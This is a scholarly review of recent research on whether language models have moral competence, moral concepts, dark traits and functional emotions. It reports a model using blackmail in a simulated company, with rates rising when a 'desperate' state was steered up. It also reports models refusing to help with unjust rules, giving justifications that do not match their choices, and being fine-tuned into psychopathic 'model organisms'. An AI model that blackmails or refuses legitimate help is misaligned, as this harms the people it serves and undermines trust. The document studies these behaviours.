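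Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote new cases and examined the internal workings of 14 fairly small models that anyone can inspect. They used unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" to search for the *attention heads* that make "justified" or "wrong" a more likely ending. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words.

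To test whether these heads are specific to morality, the researchers used 227 pairs of phrases that five annotators had checked. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Others differed in manners, prudence, beauty or the quality of evidence, and a few involved no judgement of conduct. The researchers copied each head's activity from one phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. Heads specific to morality would account for a larger share of the change on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. But the share was the same for both when the prompt contained the word "morally", and about a tenth smaller for moral pairs when it didn't, so the models use the same heads to judge morality and other norms.

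The models could still tell the norms apart, so this result doesn't show that they treat hitting and talking in class as simply "not allowed". When Liga and colleagues had them complete a sentence classifying a phrase, the models' preferred answer matched the annotators' between 81 and 92 per cent of the time. One general capacity can judge different kinds of norm without confusing them, and some psychologists think people judge norms this way too. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that the models have something like moral concepts, which Semler requires. It didn't test whether they would still call hitting wrong if an authority allowed it, and larger models may work differently.

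*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the internal patterns for six moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, overlap more than those for comparable non-moral concepts. Although this seems to contradict the study above, both findings can be true, since a model may store moral concepts close together and still reach every kind of verdict through the same heads.

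Models also rate wrongdoing much as people do. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), most models gave breaches of mere social norms an average score of about zero. Only the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. On average, the models rated harm and unfairness more severely than people did, and disloyalty and defiance of authority less severely. More psychopathic prisoners give less weight to harm and fairness than other prisoners do, which is nearly the opposite pattern. But developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so these ratings don't show how much a model would weigh harm when it had a task to finish.

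Another part of Himma's "knowing right from wrong" is applying rules correctly, which one can do without seeing any point in them. In a classic puzzle, people decide which facts to check to find out whether a rule holds. To enforce a rule that beer drinkers must be over 18, for example, you check what the 16-year-old is drinking and how old the beer drinker is. People find this easier than the same puzzle about a rule that only describes something, such as which numbers go with which letters. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same difference in every model it tested. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, solved 67.5 per cent of the puzzles about obligations and permissions, but only 40 per cent of those about descriptions.

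A moral agent should also recognize when people have no obligation to follow a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) uses 1,290 cases to test whether models will help people get round rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. As its full title says, models refuse. This resembles the way Blair's psychopaths called nearly everything wrong, and it may be just as uninformative, because developers may prefer a model that refuses too often to one that helps somebody break a good law. If so, a model might refuse even when it can tell a bad rule from a good one.

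### Approved answers and moral competence

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that tests of models mostly check whether the models' verdicts match people's. Researchers now distinguish moral *performance* (giving acceptable answers) from moral *competence* (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments. UAB, the university of one of Haas's co-authors, gives the example of a hospital that would want to know a model was competent before relying on it to allocate organs for transplant.

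In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) propose testing five abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying what reasons those features provide, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. They object that most tests use prepackaged stories that already highlight the relevant features. In real life, a manager may have to notice a line about a missing safety guard in a long email about invoices. Their method better tests what Semler calls sensitivity to moral considerations, but it doesn't test concern for others, since someone who notices the missing guard may still not care who gets hurt.

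*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares what 13 models said with what they chose, using Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. Some gave advanced justifications for less advanced choices, like a person who talks about universal human rights and then picks the option that keeps him out of trouble. The paper suggests that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". Other findings fit this. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models' scores on a Kohlberg-type test fall substantially when researchers change the language or wording. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models adjust their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

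The mismatch between models' words and choices counts against their being answerable, because an answerable agent gives the reasons that actually led to its choice. The mismatch doesn't show that models lack moral understanding, since hypocrites also understand morality. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models have no childhood and so don't pass through Kohlberg's stages of moral development. A high score on a test of those stages may only mean that models are good at talking about rights and social contracts.

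*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains why neither reading a model's reasoning nor inspecting its internal activity can yet confirm that its verdicts rest on moral considerations. The written reasoning can justify an answer that came from a bias it never mentions, and researchers can trace only some of the causes inside smaller models. The paper therefore proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation of moral reasoning will break down. This should expose poor imitations, but a skilled one may pass, and a model that does reason morally may defend its argument badly and fail.

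Failure is also hard to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail because of the test's format. A model that cannot produce an answer in the required form, for example, may still assign the right answer a high probability. The paper also warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. That warning is fair for any single test, but it is a weaker defence of models whose answers change with the language of the question.

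Lu argues that current models cannot reason morally, because they predict the next word and don't derive the principles they should follow. Predicting the next word is a weak reason to rule out moral reasoning, especially for Lu, who defines it by what a system can do, not by the process it uses. Lu's idea of what would count as evidence is better. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, most people credited its designers' rules and a great deal of calculation. But when AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, professionals began to study its new strategies and to say that it understood the game. Similarly, the case that a system reasons morally would be stronger if it developed moral principles that its training didn't supply and that people could learn from. It would be harder, though, to tell whether a new moral principle was an insight or a mistake than to tell whether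 a new Go strategy was good, because a strategy can be judged by whether it wins.

### Questionnaires about dark traits

Psychologists group psychopathy with narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for gain, and call the three the "Dark Triad". In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for all three traits. For each trait, the models chose between responses to about 1,000 everyday situations. They scored lowest on psychopathy, with most models close to zero.

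These scores depended heavily on the setting described in the prompt. When the prompt described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre, all seven models scored lower on psychopathy. When it told them to appear ruthless for a senior management job, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points, and several models' scores for psychopathy also rose sharply. Human psychopaths may also fake their answers to make a good impression, but a person who does this is hiding a real opinion, and it is unclear whether a model has one.

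Popa and colleagues think questionnaires designed for people are unsuitable for models, because these questionnaires rely on the respondent being able to look inward and having a stable personality. They cite research in which models often agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Their own test avoids some of these problems by using questions about situations, but choosing a response to an imaginary situation is not the same as acting in a real one.

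In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires and dilemmas to 318 people and seven models. They then trained copies of the models on the most psychopathic answers to a 64-item questionnaire. For OpenAI's models they used only 44 of the items, because the other 20 broke the company's rules. The table gives average results before and after this training.

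| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, on a different questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Not enjoying other people's pain (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
| Accepting harm that serves the greater good | 49.6% | 70.6% |
| Accepting harm that even utilitarians would reject | 22.3% | 50.2% |

The trained models look like textbook psychopaths, with normal cognitive empathy and little aversion to suffering. But they scored higher on Machiavellianism, at 3.96, than on psychopathy. The training may have taught them to play a generic villain rather than given them the specific deficits of psychopathy.

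More strangely, the original models rated themselves at 4.53 for sharing other people's feelings but only 3.62 for recognising them. Models are good at recognising feelings in text, but nobody has shown that they share any. These models were probably answering as a kind person would. Such questionnaires therefore provide almost no evidence about affective empathy or guilt, whether a model's score is high or low.

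The experiment is more relevant to attributability, which requires an agent to have its own ends and commitments. If a few dozen questionnaire answers can turn a considerate model into a callous one, its considerateness was not very firmly its own. Brainwashing can also change people, as in Mele's story of Beth, but it takes much more than a few dozen questionnaire answers.

### States that work like emotions

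*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions inside a model instead of asking it about them. They found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the representation of "desperate" and weakened that of "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

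This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because changing the internal state changed what the model did. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", states that affect its behaviour the way emotions affect ours, but they don't claim that Claude feels them.

The experiment establishes only what the states cause, so it could not show that the model feels anything. A novelist who knows how desperate people behave can write a convincing blackmailer while feeling calm. Zare (2026) reports in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that Claude's representations of a speaker's emotions overlap with those it uses for characters in stories. Strengthening the "desperate" representation may therefore make the model act as a desperate character would. This would explain the blackmail without any feeling, though it doesn't prove there was none.

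Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these states work like emotions. In people, fear temporarily changes attention, decisions and readiness to act. They argue that because the structure of Claude's processing is fixed, its representations only affect its output, as any other feature of the context does. They also note that an emotion such as fear has no consistent pattern in the human brain, so a consistent pattern in a model looks more like a concept than an emotion.

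Goldenberg and Gross's first argument is not decisive. When a woman sees a snake, her brain doesn't rewire itself, but her attention still shifts. Researchers would need to test whether a model in a "desperate" state also weights information differently, and for how long. Goldenberg and Gross would accept such evidence, since they don't think emotions require a body or consciousness. Their second argument assumes that emotions in a machine would be organised as they are in people.

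Accounts of moral agency differ on whether any of this matters. Himma, Véliz and Aaltola would not count a state that nobody feels. Floridi and Sanders would only need to know what the model does. For Semler, an unfelt emotion could matter if it helped or hindered the model in responding to moral reasons. Here it seems to have hindered the model, since the reasons against blackmail stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed. That alone doesn't exclude the model from moral agency, because desperate people also do things they would normally refuse.

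The experiment also concerned desperation and calm, not guilt. In a test closer to the case of psychopathy, researchers would strengthen a model's representation of guilt and check whether the model then admitted and repaired harm it had done. If it did, it would have something that worked like guilt, perhaps without any feelings, whereas the philosophers' psychopath has feelings but no guilt.

Some recent accounts find current models lacking for other reasons. Zare thinks a machine could have an emotional character only if it had a body to maintain, a continuing history and a model of itself that connected this history to lasting values. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask who counts as a person with claims on society, which is a different question from who is a moral agent. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they say a person needs a capacity for a sense of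 justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that a machine could have both without feeling anything, but that today's systems have neither and engineers would probably have to build them in deliberately. On both views, a chatbot's lack of lasting commitments is at least as serious as any lack of feeling.

### What the public believes

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each person saw 13 of these, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a bad outcome.

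People rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they gave AI systems more moral agency than these low ratings for feeling would suggest. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored highest among the systems, about the same as a chimpanzee but below a corporation and an adult human. Many people evidently think something can bear some responsibility without being able to feel, which slightly supports Semler against Véliz.

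This point carries little weight, because the questions don't separate acting wrongly from causing harm. Someone who says it would be very wrong for a car to hit a pedestrian may only mean that the accident would be terrible. This could explain why a car scored highest for moral agency rather than a chatbot, even though chatbots are the ones that discuss morality. The same explanation fits Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. People rated it the highest of any AI system for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency, perhaps because it can't physically hurt anyone.

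People can be wrong about what a system is like. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people credited ChatGPT with more agency and more experience after seeing its replies to just three prompts. The system itself was no different after they read the replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that when people rate models' moral advice highly, they are evaluating the advice, and their ratings don't show that the model understands it.

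Coeckelbergh could reply that virtual moral agency depends on appearances, so a survey is the right way to look for it. But he would also want to know how the car appears to people who have read more about it than the survey's two sentences. Ladak and colleagues treat the high ratings mainly as a warning to designers, because people who hold a car responsible for a crash may pay less attention to the company that built it.
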